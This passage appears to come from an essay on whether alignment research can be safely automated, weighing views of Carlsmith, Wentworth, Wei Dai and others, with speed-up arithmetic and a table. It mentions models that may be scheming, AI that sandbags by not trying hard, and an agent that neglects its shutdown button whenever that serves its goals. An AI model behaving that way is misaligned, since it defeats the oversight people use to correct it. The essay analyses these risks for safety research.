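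Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will take conceptual research. He hopes people can first build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that this step won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested. He compares it to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't necessarily require doing much physics oneself. Automated experiments could then help people learn to evaluate conceptual work. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people spot mistakes they had missed. They could also train a model on easy problems, check its answers to harder ones, and use the results to predict how far to trust it on problems that nobody can check.

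These are good experiments, but they rely on somebody knowing where the mistakes are. A planted mistake makes an argument wrong by standards people already accept, and for corrigibility those standards may be wrong.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that ordinary experimental science needs conceptual progress too. The reader had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. A researcher who trusts only data would conclude that biology is messy and that measurements depend on the method. The reader thought that one of the measurements rested on an unstated false assumption, and that finding such an assumption is conceptual work. The July experiment with Claude supports this objection, because the persona agent ran its experiments competently but went wrong when it chose what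 to count as a trait.

If the objection is right, automating the empirical half first doesn't avoid the problem of concepts. But it may make the problem easier, because a false assumption in an experiment eventually produces inconsistent results.

### Delegating a question that one can't state

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more pessimistic. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment to AI, like the client, won't know what to ask for or whether their request makes sense. He considers this a bigger obstacle than any weakness of the AI.

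Wentworth gives the example of somebody who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its own plan. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, show that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The user's boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy, although the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth calls this an unusually obvious mistake and expects the real ones to be subtler. Trial and error won't correct them if people don't notice the failures.

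A reviewer replies below the essay that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If people could not recognize a correct solution to alignment, a person who found one could not convince anybody, which the reviewer thinks is unrealistic.

The earlier cases support both sides. In 1928 nobody could have stated exactly what a procedure was, but within about a decade many logicians recognized Turing's definition as a good one. Galois's readers, however, rejected an approach that later proved far more useful than the one they knew. The shutdown button is somewhere in between. Anyone can see the fault once someone works out the maintenance example, but a person who never asks about maintenance will not find it. Wentworth advises people to study the hard parts of alignment themselves. He doesn't require them to state the whole problem before they delegate it, and thinks that even partial understanding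 would make delegation safer.

Trusted AI systems could also supply some of the missing questions. One system could propose a definition while another looks for cases in which it gives absurd results. This would probably have exposed the maintenance problem quickly. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with relying on this method. First, breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and experts may still disagree about some of them, such as how much an experiment on one model shows about another. Second, the systems may miss the same problems because their training and data overlap. A system may also find the decisive faults but treat them as minor, as the AI reviewer in the July experiment did.

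### Wei Dai's worry about philosophical competence

Some questions in alignment are also old questions in philosophy, such as what a person really wants and when persuasion becomes manipulation. The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that AI will improve more slowly at philosophy than at science and technology. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares this problem to that of the image generators of the time, which drew beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers. Developers could expect to fix the hands because anyone can see when a hand is wrong, more photographs are easy to take, and people understand how hands work. Philosophy is harder because there is little good text to train on, nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right, and philosophers don't have an explicit account of how they make progress.

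Image generators did get much better at hands, as Dai later noted. That fits his explanation, but it doesn't show that philosophy will be harder in the way he fears, because language models can learn from centuries of philosophical writing without anyone having formulated the rules. In 2025, Carlsmith already found them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also points out that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about its conclusions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he treats philosophy as a narrower domain than the conceptual research that alignment may need, so a system could be poor at some philosophy and still useful for alignment.

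Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* offers three reasons for optimism. Philosophy requires no physical experiments, so it could go quickly. Superintelligent systems could devise ways to make AI philosophically competent. And a machine could presumably imitate whatever lets people know things about philosophy. This last reason makes eventual competence plausible but doesn't show when it will come. Help from superintelligent systems would come too late for anyone who needs the philosophy to build a superintelligence safely.

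In the discussion of Dai's essay, one reader asks why people would hand power to AI systems they know to be bad at philosophy, since nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. Dai answers this elsewhere by distinguishing two ways that handing over alignment research could fail. An AI might not try very hard, or it might try and still make innocent mistakes on the hardest problems. Dai thinks the second could be more dangerous because people are less likely to notice it. They can see a lack of effort even on easy tasks, but a mistaken solution to a hard problem may look good to both them and the AI.

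Another reader suggests postponing the philosophy, because people can produce good philosophy later with AI's help as long as they keep control of it. This would remove many questions from the list, including most of ethics, but not corrigibility, which is meant to keep people in control. The delay could also be long. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that it could take at least several decades to understand how philosophy itself works, an understanding he thinks people may need to defend themselves against manipulation by AI.

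### Why a wrong definition costs more than in mathematics

Mathematicians argued over the definition of a polyhedron for much of the nineteenth century. The bad definitions did little harm, because a theorem proved using one was still true of the solids that definition covered. Anyone who disliked a definition could propose another, and the counterexamples stayed available for as long as people needed to think about them.

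In alignment, developers may act on a definition before anyone finds a counterexample to it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from bad judgement by trying again, as physicists did when they gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may deploy it, and may not get a second attempt.

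A capable system can also make a poor definition worse by optimizing for it, whereas a crystal doesn't change its shape to escape a definition of "polyhedron". An agent that follows the compensation rule will neglect its button whenever doing so helps it reach its goals, and a more capable agent will find more ways to satisfy the rule without being corrigible. When agents write the measures themselves, people may find the flaws harder to see, and anything that later agents optimize for those measures will inherit the flaws.

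A shared definition also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose developers think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten use the same definition, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the studies reveal nothing, the probability of scheming is about 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or roughly 5%. Further studies with the same definition would hardly reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of error without the numbers, and add that people may not know which assumptions the studies share.

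The argument applies most strongly to definitions that support decisions developers can't reverse, because a mistake in one would do a lot of harm. A mistaken measure of sycophancy in a small model, by contrast, would waste some compute and could be corrected in the next experiment.

### How much faster would the work go?

People could keep forming the concepts themselves and let AI do everything else. This is close to how OpenAI says it works today, and it would avoid many of the difficulties of checking definitions written by AI. But it would limit how much time AI can save.

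If concept formation takes a share *f* of the time spent on alignment research and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*), as for research in general.

Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, half of it spent forming concepts, and AI does the other half fifty times faster. That half shrinks from five years to about five weeks, but the whole programme still takes 5.1 years, only about twice as fast as before. If AI also helps people form concepts three times faster, the programme takes less than 1.8 years, about 5.7 times as fast as without AI.

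The table gives the result for other values of *f*, with everything else fifty times faster.

| Share of concept formation (*f*) | Concepts at today's pace | Concepts three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Nobody knows the value of *f* for alignment research. OpenAI's finding that high-level planning takes up little of its agents' output doesn't tell us, because it measures what people delegate and not how they spend their own time. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The value of *f* must also vary a lot between projects. It may be close to zero for training a model to resist prompt injection and more than half for work on corrigibility.

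The two parts may not be separable either. Faster experiments and proofs can also help people form concepts, which would make the column for unchanged concepts too pessimistic. If automation instead slows people down in forming concepts, as Tao's argument about mathematics suggests it might, the column is too optimistic. Agents might also spend months working on a definition that people later discard, though at fifty times the speed they could quickly redo the useful part.

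Alignment research also has to keep pace with capabilities research. More of capabilities research consists of improving a score, so its *f* is probably smaller. If *f* were 10% for capabilities research and 50% for alignment research, the same AI systems would speed up the first 8.5 times and the second only twice. In the LessWrong discussion, Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may well be easier to automate. He therefore thinks it extremely important that developers hold back on capabilities, even if they succeed in automating alignment research.
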